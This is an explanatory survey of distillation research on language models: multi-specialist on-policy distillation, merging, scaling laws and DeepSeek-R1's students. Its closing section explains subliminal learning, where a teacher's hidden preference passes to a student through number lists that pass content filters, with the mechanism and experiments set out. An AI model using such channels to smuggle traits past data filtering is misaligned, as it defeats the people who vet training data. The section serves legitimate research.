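Each specialist's weight reflects its importance. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA added a similar stage to avoid relying only on successive rounds of RL. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, it distilled four specialists, including one for using tools with images and one for video. A tenth of the mixture was a "self-anchor", which presumably keeps the student close to its own earlier behaviour.

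Developers divide the subjects among specialists in different ways. Motif 3 had seven specialists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation, while *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes one for reasoning and one for agentic tasks. Its developers first fine-tuned the student briefly on text that the specialists had written, so that its answers were closer to the specialists' when on-policy training began.

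*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that MiMo-V2-Flash, a Xiaomi model with 309 billion weights, matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks. On the other two, for following instructions and fixing software, it closed 84% and 88% of the gap. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) says its combined model is slightly worse than the separate specialists, and attributes this to limited capacity and interference between subjects. To reduce the decline, the developers trained the model on a distillation loss and an ordinary RL reward together.

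### Learning from a better-informed self

A model can also act as its own teacher if it has better information. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training a coding model this way. In one example, the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist and gets an error. One error among hundreds of tool calls barely changes the reward for the whole task, so RL does little to discourage it. Cursor's system goes back to that message and inserts a reminder that lists the available tools. With this reminder, the model gives the wrong tool less probability and a valid one more. The student, which is the same model without the reminder, learns to match those probabilities for that message. After training, the model should behave as if the reminder were there.

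The method can fail if the hint contains information that the student can't work out. If the hint gave the answer to a sum, the teacher would write it with confidence, and the student might learn only to be confident too. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the privilege illusion in *DOPD*. Even when they gave the teacher hints that left out the answer and the detailed steps, the student improved only early in training, then got worse as its output lost variety.

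Yu and colleagues looked for tokens where a stronger teacher was more able than its student. They gave both models the same hint, so any remaining disagreement could not come from the hint alone. When they switched off distillation on the fifth of tokens with the largest remaining disagreement, a language model made only about half its usual gain after 100 steps. Switching it off on a random fifth made almost no difference. A small share of tokens therefore seems to provide much of the useful signal.

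The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on a mix of its own company documents and general chat, then distilled the original model into the fine-tuned one using chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

| Model | Questions about company documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| After fine-tuning | 36% | 79% |
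| After distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

The distillation restored most of the lost ability to follow instructions without removing the new knowledge. Hugging Face reports that the developers of GLM-5 used an earlier checkpoint in a similar way, to recover skills that had declined over several stages of RL.

### Distilling specialists or merging them

Merging also aims to make one model from many specialists, but the reports on DeepSeek-V4 and KAT-Coder-V2 both reject it, saying it degrades performance. Ma and colleagues tested that claim by comparing six ways to make one model good at maths, following instructions and software engineering. Four of the methods combined the same three specialists, which came from one starting model, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. The other two trained the starting model directly with RL, without using the specialists. The table gives the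 share of the gap between the starting model and each specialist that each method closed.

| Method | Maths | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| RL on one subject after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| RL on all subjects mixed | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
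| On-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

On-policy distillation had the highest average and the most even results, but its lead over task arithmetic was small in absolute terms. The maths specialist was 9.3 points better than the starting model, so the difference between 91% and 73% of that gain is 1.7 points, or about one of the test's sixty problems. On software the lead was 1.6 points, or about 8 of 500 tasks. A careful merge came close to distillation without any training, while a plain average did badly. In the earlier merges of Qwen3 specialists, averaging also diluted each one's update too much.

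Unlike merging, distillation doesn't require models with the same base, although industrial recipes usually use models that share one. Ma and colleagues found that teachers descended from the student's starting checkpoint were critical for stable training. When teacher and student begin close together, the first updates are small. Specialists suitable for distillation are therefore often suitable for merging, and several teams now do both.

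Chang and colleagues did this with five specialists they had made from one image-and-text model. A model that matched the best specialist in every subject would have scored 70.9.

| Starting point for the student | Before distillation | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| Equal-weight merge of the five | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Merge with tuned weights | 68.5 | 69.8 |
| Strongest single specialist | 68.4 | 69.7 |

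Merging improved the student about as much as 200 distillation updates on the original model, which brought that model to 67.7. Distillation then raised the merged student's scores in all five subjects, most on benchmarks where the teacher was still well ahead. On tasks about physical space, the final student scored 57.1 and its teacher 56.0, because the merge had already brought in strengths from other specialists.

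Two features of the experiment make the merge look better than it is. More than half of its 9.5-point gain came from one subject, finding items on a computer screen, and two of the specialists had already trained on several subjects. The strongest specialist scored higher than the equal-weight merge, and after distillation it was only 0.1 points behind the merge. In a fairer test, with four specialists that had each trained on one subject, the merge was 1.4 points ahead of the best specialist after 100 updates.

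Starting from a merged model can also help where on-policy distillation alone struggles. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a student based on Qwen3 4B learned well from a finance teacher trained with RL but poorly from tool-use and medical teachers trained with supervised fine-tuning. A likely reason is that RL mostly changes how often a model writes things it could already write, while supervised fine-tuning can teach it to write things it never would have. On-policy distillation corrects only what the student writes, so it teaches little if the student never writes anything like the teacher's answers. Merging beforehand moves the student towards all the teachers at once, without another round of mixed training.

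*Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) points out that a student and a teacher can write quite differently and still solve the same number of problems, so a large KL divergence does not show that there is any ability left to transfer. Its method starts from a task arithmetic merge, then checks both models' answers and puts more effort into subjects where the teacher still gets more right.

*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) blurs the distinction between the two approaches. Each specialist answers a few hundred problems in its subject, and a program records how the activations in every layer vary together. The program then calculates each layer's weights in the combined model directly from those records, with no gradient steps. On Olmo 3 7B, an open model, the combined model kept most of the gains of a maths specialist and a code specialist, and was more accurate on average than either.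 Using answers written by the student, the defining feature of on-policy distillation, did not improve it.

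## How much of a teacher's capability a student acquires

The most systematic measurements come from pre-training, where researchers can set the size of both models and the amount of text each one sees. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on English web text, in runs of up to 512 billion tokens. They wanted a formula to predict how good a student would be before training it.

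### A formula for the student's loss

The measure is the ordinary language-model loss on real text, which shows how well the students predict text, not how closely they copy the teacher. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, with no weight on the actual next token.

For ordinary training, researchers already had a formula of this kind. A model with N weights that trains on D tokens has:

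loss = E + (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger or is trained on more text, though by less and less. The constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs.

For a distilled student, the formula starts from the teacher's loss, L, and adds a gap:

student's loss = L + gap

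gap = L^(−c₀) × (1 + (L ÷ (d × L₀))^(1/f))^(−c₁f) × (A ÷ N^α′ + B ÷ D^β′)^γ′

N is now the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens used in distillation. L₀ is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on D tokens. The last factor works as it does in ordinary training, so a bigger student or a longer distillation narrows the gap. The first two factors depend on the teacher, and both grow as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to match.

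Past a certain point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, an effect called the capacity gap. In an invented example, three teachers have losses of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.2, and small students of the same design, each trained on one teacher, end up 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 above them, at 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0. The third teacher is the best, but the second produces the best student. Busbridge and colleagues observed the capacity gap directly and tie it to the ratio L ÷ L₀, which compares how well the teacher and the student can learn, something that depends only partly on their size.

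A teacher's size and training text affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher with a long training run worked as well as a large one with a short run if their losses were equal.

The formula fitted the measured losses to within about 1%. On a loss of 2.5, that is 0.025 nats, which changes perplexity by about 2.5%. (Perplexity is e raised to the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) Many of the gains from distillation are no larger than this error. The formula also always gives a positive gap, so it cannot describe a student that beats its teacher, although some of the measured students did.

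Distilled students did better than ordinarily trained ones when training tokens were limited, but with enough tokens ordinary training always caught up and overtook distillation. Larger students needed more tokens to reach that point. Training on real text eventually brings a model to the best solution its size allows, while a distilled student is limited by how good its teacher is and how well it can copy that teacher.

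### Weak, equal and oversized teachers

In their experiments with 24 teachers, Lu and Liu kept the real text in the mixture and measured accuracy as well as loss. They compared their student, which had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 50 billion tokens, with the same model trained without a teacher. For most of the teachers, the table gives the student's average gain in accuracy over 15 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

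| Teacher's training text | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion tokens | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion tokens | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 100 billion tokens | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion tokens | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

These are percentages of the student's score without a teacher, which averaged 40.1%, so a gain of 4.3% is about 1.7 points. After 300 billion tokens of training, the 8-billion-weight teacher scored 46.6%, and its student closed only about a sixth of the gap between 40.1% and the teacher's score. The teacher of the student's own size scored 43.2% after the same amount of training, and its student closed a little over half of the gap. The 8-billion-weight teacher helped its student most after only 30 billion tokens,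 when it scored 42.7%.

Even a teacher weaker than the student could help. The 0.7-billion-weight model trained on 30 billion tokens scored more than two points below the student but raised the student's accuracy by 1.3%. The best mixture relied mostly on the real text.

The teacher with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 50 billion tokens, differs from the student only in its random seed. Distilling from it improved the student's accuracy by 1.5%, or about 0.6 points. Part of the gain probably comes from the extra information in soft labels, whichever model supplies them. Part may come from extra data, because the different seed also gave the teacher a different sample of text from the same collection. The gain is small, however, and Lu and Liu chose the best of six mixtures separately for each teacher on each type of test, which favours lucky results. The 3.5% improvement in perplexity on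 unfamiliar kinds of text is firmer evidence that this teacher helped.

These results partly confirm the earlier formula. On held-out text from the training collection, when the teacher's weight in the mixture was high, the student's improvement depended only on the teacher's loss, not its size. The rule failed on eleven other collections, including code, legal judgments and medical questions. There, smaller teachers produced better students than larger teachers with a lower loss, which Lu and Liu attribute to the smaller teachers having seen more text. A formula fitted to one kind of text can therefore pick the wrong teacher for other kinds.

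### Transferring the results of reinforcement learning

Pre-training distillation transfers a general ability to predict text. Bao and colleagues measured the transfer of a narrower ability, the maths skill a teacher gains from RL. They took Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, briefly fine-tuned each to follow instructions, then trained a copy of each with RL on 14,800 maths problems to make five teachers. They used on-policy distillation to train a student of each size from each teacher, 25 pairs in all, and tested the students on 6,300 other problems.

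At all five model sizes, when the teacher and student were the same size, the student's best score was within half a point of the score that model reached when trained directly with RL. The comparison slightly favors distillation because it uses the student's best score during training but the RL run's final score.

Every student that was larger than its teacher ended up scoring higher than the teacher. This is less remarkable for the most unequal pairs, where the student started well ahead. The 14-billion-weight student scored about 72% before distillation, while its 0.5-billion-weight teacher scored 39.8%. Distillation from that teacher still raised the student's score to 77.7%. A teacher of the student's own size raised it to 87.3%, so the smaller teacher produced a little over a third as much improvement.

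Teachers larger than the student added little and could lower its score. The smallest student's best score was 40.8% with a 3-billion-weight teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion-weight one and 37.7% with the largest.

Bao and colleagues fitted the peak scores with this law:

student's error = 0.97 × S^(−0.30) × T^0.27 × (teacher's error)^0.95

S and T are the sizes of the student and teacher in billions of weights, and a model's error is the share of problems it gets wrong. When the teacher is larger than the student, the law uses the size and score of a teacher the same size as the student, because the gains level off at that point. Doubling the student's size cuts its error by about a fifth, and halving the teacher's error nearly halves the student's. But a teacher twice as large with the same score raises the student's error by about a fifth.

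That last term is surprising, but an experiment with two teachers supports it. One teacher, with 1.5 billion weights, had finished its RL and scored 63.6%. The other, with 3 billion weights, scored 66.0% because its RL was stopped early, after 58 of 580 updates. For a 7-billion-weight student, the law predicts a score of about 77% with the smaller teacher and 74% with the larger one. The measured scores were 77.5% and 73.8%, so the student did better with the lower-scoring teacher.

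A likely explanation is that the student gains from whatever RL changed in the teacher. The larger model owed most of its score to pre-training, and the student, which was larger still, already had that knowledge. Another experiment supports this explanation. It used chains of models in which only the 0.5-billion-weight model was trained with RL, and each distilled student then taught the next size up. The second model in the chain scored 53.0%, far above the original expert's 39.8%, but was a slightly worse teacher. Its 3-billion-weight student peaked at 60.4%, compared with 61.4% for one taught directly by the original expert. The longest chain ended at 76.8%, below the 77.7% from direct transfer.

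The law rests on less data than the count of 25 pairs suggests. Across those pairs, a teacher's size and its score rise together almost perfectly, so no fit to them could separate the two effects. The evidence that separates them comes from five extra students in the chain experiments and the test with the early-stopped teacher, and each result comes from a single run.

The training curves also show why a student should stop copying its teacher at some point. At first, accuracy rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence between the student and its own starting version. Small changes to the weights should produce this pattern, because a step of size s changes accuracy in proportion to s and the divergence in proportion to s². Later, accuracy levelled off for some students and fell for others, most clearly those with the smallest teacher. Wherever accuracy fell, the teacher's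 reward kept rising, so the students were still becoming more like their teachers, but by then they were copying their weaknesses.

Training on a weak teacher's text immediately passes on its weaknesses. One pass of fine-tuning on solutions written by the 0.5-billion-weight expert lowered every student's score to roughly the expert's. On-policy distillation afterwards didn't repair the damage, and the 14-billion-weight student peaked 19.4 points lower than it did without that first step. When teacher and student were the same size, training on the teacher's text scored less than a point lower than on-policy distillation.

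### Teachers from another family

All of Bao and colleagues' models belong to one family. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shared origin matters, using on-policy distillation and students from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill group. A 7-billion-weight student learned from either Polaris-7B, which was descended from that same student, or Light-R1-14B, which came from a different base. Light-R1-14B was clearly more accurate than Polaris-7B, but it produced a much weaker student. On long problems made by chaining several shorter ones together, its student barely improved.

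After training only on English maths questions, students of related teachers scored nearly as well as their teachers on that kind of question, on Chinese maths questions and on long chained problems. Their programming improved too. Students of unrelated teachers improved mostly on the kind of question used in the distillation. Li and colleagues think that a shared origin makes the two models' ways of choosing tokens compatible, so the student can become more like the teacher overall.

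A student can acquire a teacher's weaknesses along with its strengths. One related teacher, trained for maths, was worse at science than its student. Distillation lowered the student's score on a science test, even when all the practice questions were about maths.

*Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports results for two models with different developers and vocabularies, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B as the teacher and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B as the student. Before distillation, the student averaged 18.3% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with the teacher's 39.6%. After 100 updates, the distilled students scored between 20.5% and 26.9%, depending on the method, which closed 10% to 40% of the gap.

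### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known measurements of distillation from a strong reasoning model are nearly two years old. DeepSeek trained R1, a model with 671 billion weights, by RL, then trained much smaller Qwen2.5 and Llama students on 800,000 examples R1 generated. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the students' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which R1 scored 71.5%.

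The paper doesn't give the students' scores before distillation, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives GPQA scores for the base models, which can be used to estimate roughly how much of the gap between student and teacher was closed.

| Student's size | Before | After | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights | 48.0 | 62.1 | 60% |
| 14 billion weights | 32.8 | 59.1 | 68% |
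| 7 billion weights | 36.4 (general version) | 49.1 | 36% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 24.2 (general version) | 33.8 | 20% |

The students' final scores fall steadily as the models get smaller, but the share of the gap each student closed is less certain because the starting scores are uncertain. DeepSeek started its two smallest students from maths versions of Qwen2.5, so the scores of the general versions only approximate their starting points, and the 1.5-billion-weight general version did no better than guessing among four options. Alibaba also tested its models with five solved examples in the prompt. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-weight base model scored only 34.9% without such examples. Using that figure, the largest student closed 74% of the gap instead of 60%. The thirteen-point difference between the two starting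 scores also shows how much of this model's science ability a better prompt could bring out.

Maths gives a cleaner comparison, because *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested the two small maths models before and after distillation using the same procedure. The table also includes the 32-billion-weight model, using Hu and colleagues' score from before distillation and DeepSeek's score from after it. R1 itself scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 97.3% on MATH-500, which has easier problems.

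| Student's size | AIME 2024, before and after | Share of the gap closed | MATH-500, before and after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 11.3 → 28.7 | 25% | 51.7 → 84.9 | 73% |
| 7 billion weights | 20.7 → 52.3 | 53% | 64.3 → 94.1 | 90% |
| 32 billion weights | 16.8 → 72.6 | 89% | 70.1 → 94.3 | 89% |

AIME has only 30 problems, and the two small students' scores vary by about five points between runs, but the pattern is much larger than that variation. On the easier problems, even the smallest student got most of the way to the score of a teacher over 400 times its size. On the harder ones, it got a quarter of the way, while the 32-billion-weight student got almost all the way. A figure for how much of R1's ability small models can absorb is therefore meaningful only if the difficulty of the test is also given.

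How much a student acquires also depends on the type of task. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that distillation from R1 raised logical reasoning by 9.5% in Qwen models and 19.9% in Llama models, but raised their overall scores by only 1.6% and 2.7%. Several students got worse at understanding text, extracting information from it or writing it.

### What the teacher's text has to contain

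Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that students of ChatGPT copied its style far more than its ability. That fairly describes training on ordinary chat answers, but R1's students learned from text that is mostly reasoning steps.

A student model learns little from training text that gives only the final answer to a hard question, such as "204". It has to learn to get from the question to the number in one step, which a network of limited depth often can't do. A reasoning trace breaks the same problem into hundreds of small steps, most of which the student can already do. It still needs to learn to take them in a useful order, check them, and go back when one fails.

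Hu and colleagues had R1 solve each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once, then fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model on R1's solutions.

| Test | Base model | After 920 solutions | Best model trained by RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| HMMT, a university-run maths contest | 1.9 | 34.6 | 20.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 60.0 | 57.7 |

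The last column shows the highest score on each test among three published models that other teams trained with RL from the same base model. HMMT and GPQA are better evidence than AIME that the student's gain was general, because the student had trained on earlier years of AIME.

This student copied its teacher's style too. Like R1, it often wrote "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", words that the base model and the models trained by RL alone hardly ever used. Its average answer to an AIME 2024 problem grew from 1,148 tokens to 13,975. When Hu and colleagues blocked the student from writing the most distinctive words, its score dropped but stayed comparable, and it tried other ways to reconsider its work, so it had learned more than the words. Copying the style of a reasoning trace helps because that style is largely a way of working, whereas the style students copied in 2023 was a tone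 of voice, which they could adopt without getting anything else right.

The student models had changed as well as the teachers. A Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights started with much more capability than the small LLaMA models of 2023. Given eight tries per problem, it solved 46.9% of AIME 2024 before distillation and 82.7% after. A good part of that gain is greater reliability on problems the base model could already solve with enough tries. The rise on HMMT from 10.0% to 65.0%, also with eight tries, is harder to explain that way, though eight tries are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem.

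A student's size appears to affect how many traces it needs. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared DeepSeek's students with Qwen2.5 models trained on s1K, a curated set of about 1,000 traces.

| Student's size | MATH, 1,000 traces | MATH, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples | GPQA, 1,000 traces | GPQA, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 42.6 | 81.8 | 17.7 | 40.4 |
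| 7 billion weights | 74.0 | 88.2 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 14 billion weights | 79.4 | 90.4 | 41.4 | 55.8 |
| 32 billion weights | 87.0 | 91.4 | 60.1 | 59.6 |

For the largest model, training on 1,000 traces worked as well on science questions as training on 800,000 examples. That looks like elicitation of knowledge the model already had, because a thousand worked problems can't teach much chemistry. The smallest models needed the large set for every kind of question, although part of the gap in their scores comes from different starting points, since DeepSeek's two smallest students began as maths models. On AIME, a maths competition, the large set gave better results at every size. Even the 32-billion-weight student scored 83.3% with the large set and 36.7% with the small one.

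The traces don't all have to be correct. R1 solved 85.4% of the 920 problems, and Hu and colleagues kept the roughly 134 wrong solutions in the training set. This shows that training can still work when a mostly correct set contains some errors, though it doesn't measure how much those errors hurt the student's performance. A wrong solution may contain dozens of sound steps before the mistake, and the student trains on every token.

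Li and colleagues tested this more directly, using on-policy distillation. Before training, they had each teacher try every maths problem four times and sorted the problems into sets of 25,000. One set held problems the teacher had solved all four times, another held problems it had never solved, and a third was chosen at random. Students trained on the three sets reached almost the same accuracy. Even easy school problems gave over 80% of the usual gain. They conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning rather than its answers to particular problems.

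That conclusion fits on-policy distillation, which never uses the teacher's answers. A teacher can favor a sensible next step in a problem it would fail to finish. The result doesn't show that a student could learn equally well by reading 25,000 failed solutions, which would contain the teacher's mistakes. "Never solved" is also a loose label after four tries, since a teacher with a 30% chance of success on each try would fail all four about a quarter of the time.

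Dropping the problems that the student itself could already solve helped a little, by 0.4 to 0.6 points on average.

The source of the reasoning text also matters. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) fine-tuned students on 6,000 maths solutions from either R1 or QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba. QwQ's solutions brought Qwen2.5 32B up to about QwQ's own level, but made Llama models worse on every benchmark except GSM8K, the set of school problems. R1's solutions worked better for both families. A shared origin between teacher and student therefore seems to help even when the student sees only the teacher's text.

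### The cost compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek ran the most direct comparison, giving the same 32-billion-weight base model to both methods.

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on the base model | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's text | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The RL run took more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of over five million answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Distillation used 800,000 examples, and the student only had to train on them two or three times. These counts don't translate directly into computing time, because the distillation examples were generated by R1, a far larger model.

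DeepSeek reports that creating its fine-tuning datasets, which seem to include the 800,000 examples, took 5,000 H800 GPU-hours. The reinforcement learning behind R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero took another 142,000. At $2 an hour, the total was about $294,000, not counting the pre-training of the base model.

So distillation takes little compute for a developer that already has the teacher, but the saving shrinks if the compute used to train the teacher is counted. For pre-training, Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer trains a teacher for only one student, the best student it can get is always worse than a model trained the ordinary way with the same total compute. Distillation gives a better result if the teacher already exists, will teach many students, or will serve customers itself.

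The compute used to train a small expert can also be spread across several students. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, one RL run on a model with 0.5 billion weights improved students of every larger size. The Delta-OPD variant, which rewards students only for what RL changed in the expert, raised the 14-billion-weight student's peak from 77.7% to 79.9%. RL on the large model itself gave about 87%, some seven points higher.

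## What else a student picks up, and what it does not

Test scores measure the abilities a developer meant to transfer. A student can also pick up preferences and errors that nobody meant to transfer, sometimes from text with no visible connection to them. It can also fail to pick up abilities the teacher has but does not show.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt gives the teacher a trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550", and a program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. Researchers fine-tune the student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining lists.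 Afterwards, the student often names the cat as its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5 7B. It also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces instead of numbers. But Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that the preference did not transfer when teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

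The student doesn't always acquire the teacher's exact preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals and cities, then measured how much more probable each of 30 answers became in the student. A teacher that preferred emerald could increase the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one, and in 508 of those, that other answer came from the same group, such as a similar colour.

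### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with the same weights. An invented model with two weights, p and q, shows the idea. Both weights start at 0, and they set two scores:

owl score = p + 3q

number score = p + q

Training the teacher to prefer owls moves its weights in the direction that raises the owl score fastest, say to (0.1, 0.3). Its owl score is now 1.0 and, as a side effect, its number score is 0.4. The student trains only on the number score, so its weights move in the direction that raises that score fastest until it matches the teacher's 0.4. The student's weights are then (0.2, 0.2) and its owl score is 0.8, although it has never trained on anything about owls.

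In a real network, the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of all the others. Suppose a student with different starting weights had the same number score but an owl score of p − 3q. The same training would lower its owl score to −0.4.

The general argument works the same way. Let d be the small change in the teacher's weights, and let J be a table of how strongly each output on the number prompts responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J d. If the loss is the squared difference, the student's first step is:

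step = learning rate × Jᵀ J d

The overlap between this step and d is the learning rate times the squared length of J d, which can't be negative. The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's change d, and it points partly towards d whenever d has affected the outputs on number prompts. Since d lowered the teacher's loss on owl questions, a small step that overlaps with d lowers the student's loss on those questions too.

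The theorem covers less than the experiments. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it assumes a single step from the shared weights and does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that moving the teacher further at first gives the student a clearer signal, but can later reduce the share of the change the student can recover. In the main experiment, the teacher's weights didn't change, because the preference came from a system prompt.

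In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for how a student picks up a preference that a prompt gave its teacher. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a program adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The researchers found that a prompt such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as adding one such vector, and that a student trained on the teacher's number lists learns to shift its own activations in nearly the same direction. The preference hardly transferred when they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, but it did transfer when they used the vector without the prompt. The vector's effect also predicted which preferences would not transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to Qwen2.5 7B didn't make the model name the animal, and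 students didn't acquire the preference from number lists either.

On this account, the vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. The second effect is an accident of that model's weights, so a student can learn the vector from the numbers only if its weights are similar. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), adding the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer much stronger, which also suggests that accidental connections carry the signal.

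### Is it an artefact?

Nief and colleagues argued that the effect depends on the settings of LoRA, the small adapter that most of these experiments train. An adapter's rank, the width of its tables of numbers, limits how complicated its changes to the weights can be. With 10,000 lists from each teacher, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Lower and higher ranks did worse, and full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, transferred neither preference.

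They also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. One student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt on lists from a wolf-loving teacher. It named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same prompt, 19.9% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, and 12.9% with an empty prompt.

The result about rank depended on the learning rate, which Nief and colleagues had kept the same for every rank. When Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned it separately for each rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the peak in the middle disappeared and the lowest-rank adapters transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.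 Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that made each student express the preference most, so their figures show how much can transfer, not how much would transfer in an ordinary training run.

They suggest that the preference is a simple way to fit the data. A student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the lists, but one with a narrow adapter, or with far more lists, has to find a single change that makes all of them more likely, and a shift towards cats does that. Repeating lists was less effective than adding new ones. After 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists, students with high-rank adapters named the cat less often than students that had seen 25,800 different lists twice.

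LoRA is therefore not the cause, although it makes the effect much easier to produce. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also found transfer without LoRA, using teachers given a steering vector instead of a prompt. Feng and colleagues kept the same default prompt in training and testing, so the finding about matching prompts still stands.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether teacher and student need to share their weights. They used small language models whose developers had varied the random starting weights and the pre-training data separately. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared each student with a control trained on numbers from an unmodified model. The table counts only the runs in which the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did.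 Gains are in percentage points.

| What the two base models shared | Pythia 160M: runs above every control | Median gain in those runs | OLMo 1B: runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same trained model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Random start, but not data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data, but not random start | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

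For Pythia, "data" means the order in which the models saw the same text, and for OLMo it means the collection of text itself.

The last row shows that the preference can pass between models that share neither starting weights nor data order. Among such Pythia models, 5,010 runs beat every control, when chance alone would rarely have produced more than 586. The preference also passed between models of different sizes and between the two families, and Tang and colleagues saw it with full fine-tuning as well. But the first row shows that sharing helps a lot. The median gain was 35.3 points for the same model and 0.8 for models with different starting weights and data order, and the 0.8 excludes the 81% of runs that didn't beat the controls. A few runs did much better, with a largest gain of 61.1 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long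 that the student's general language ability had suffered.

The theorem is compatible with both findings. Its "starting weights" are the ones the student has when it begins to learn from the teacher. Two Pythia models with the same random start but different data order have different weights by the end of pre-training, so only the first row of the table meets the condition. The theorem guarantees a push in the right direction when the condition holds, but it doesn't rule out other routes for models that fail to meet it.

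Tang and colleagues found evidence of one such route in the frequencies of the numbers. They replaced the numbers in the lists with random draws that matched only how often the teacher began its answers with each number. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer between identical Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Two models trained on similar text may have learned some of the same associations between numbers and animals, which would let a weak signal pass between them.

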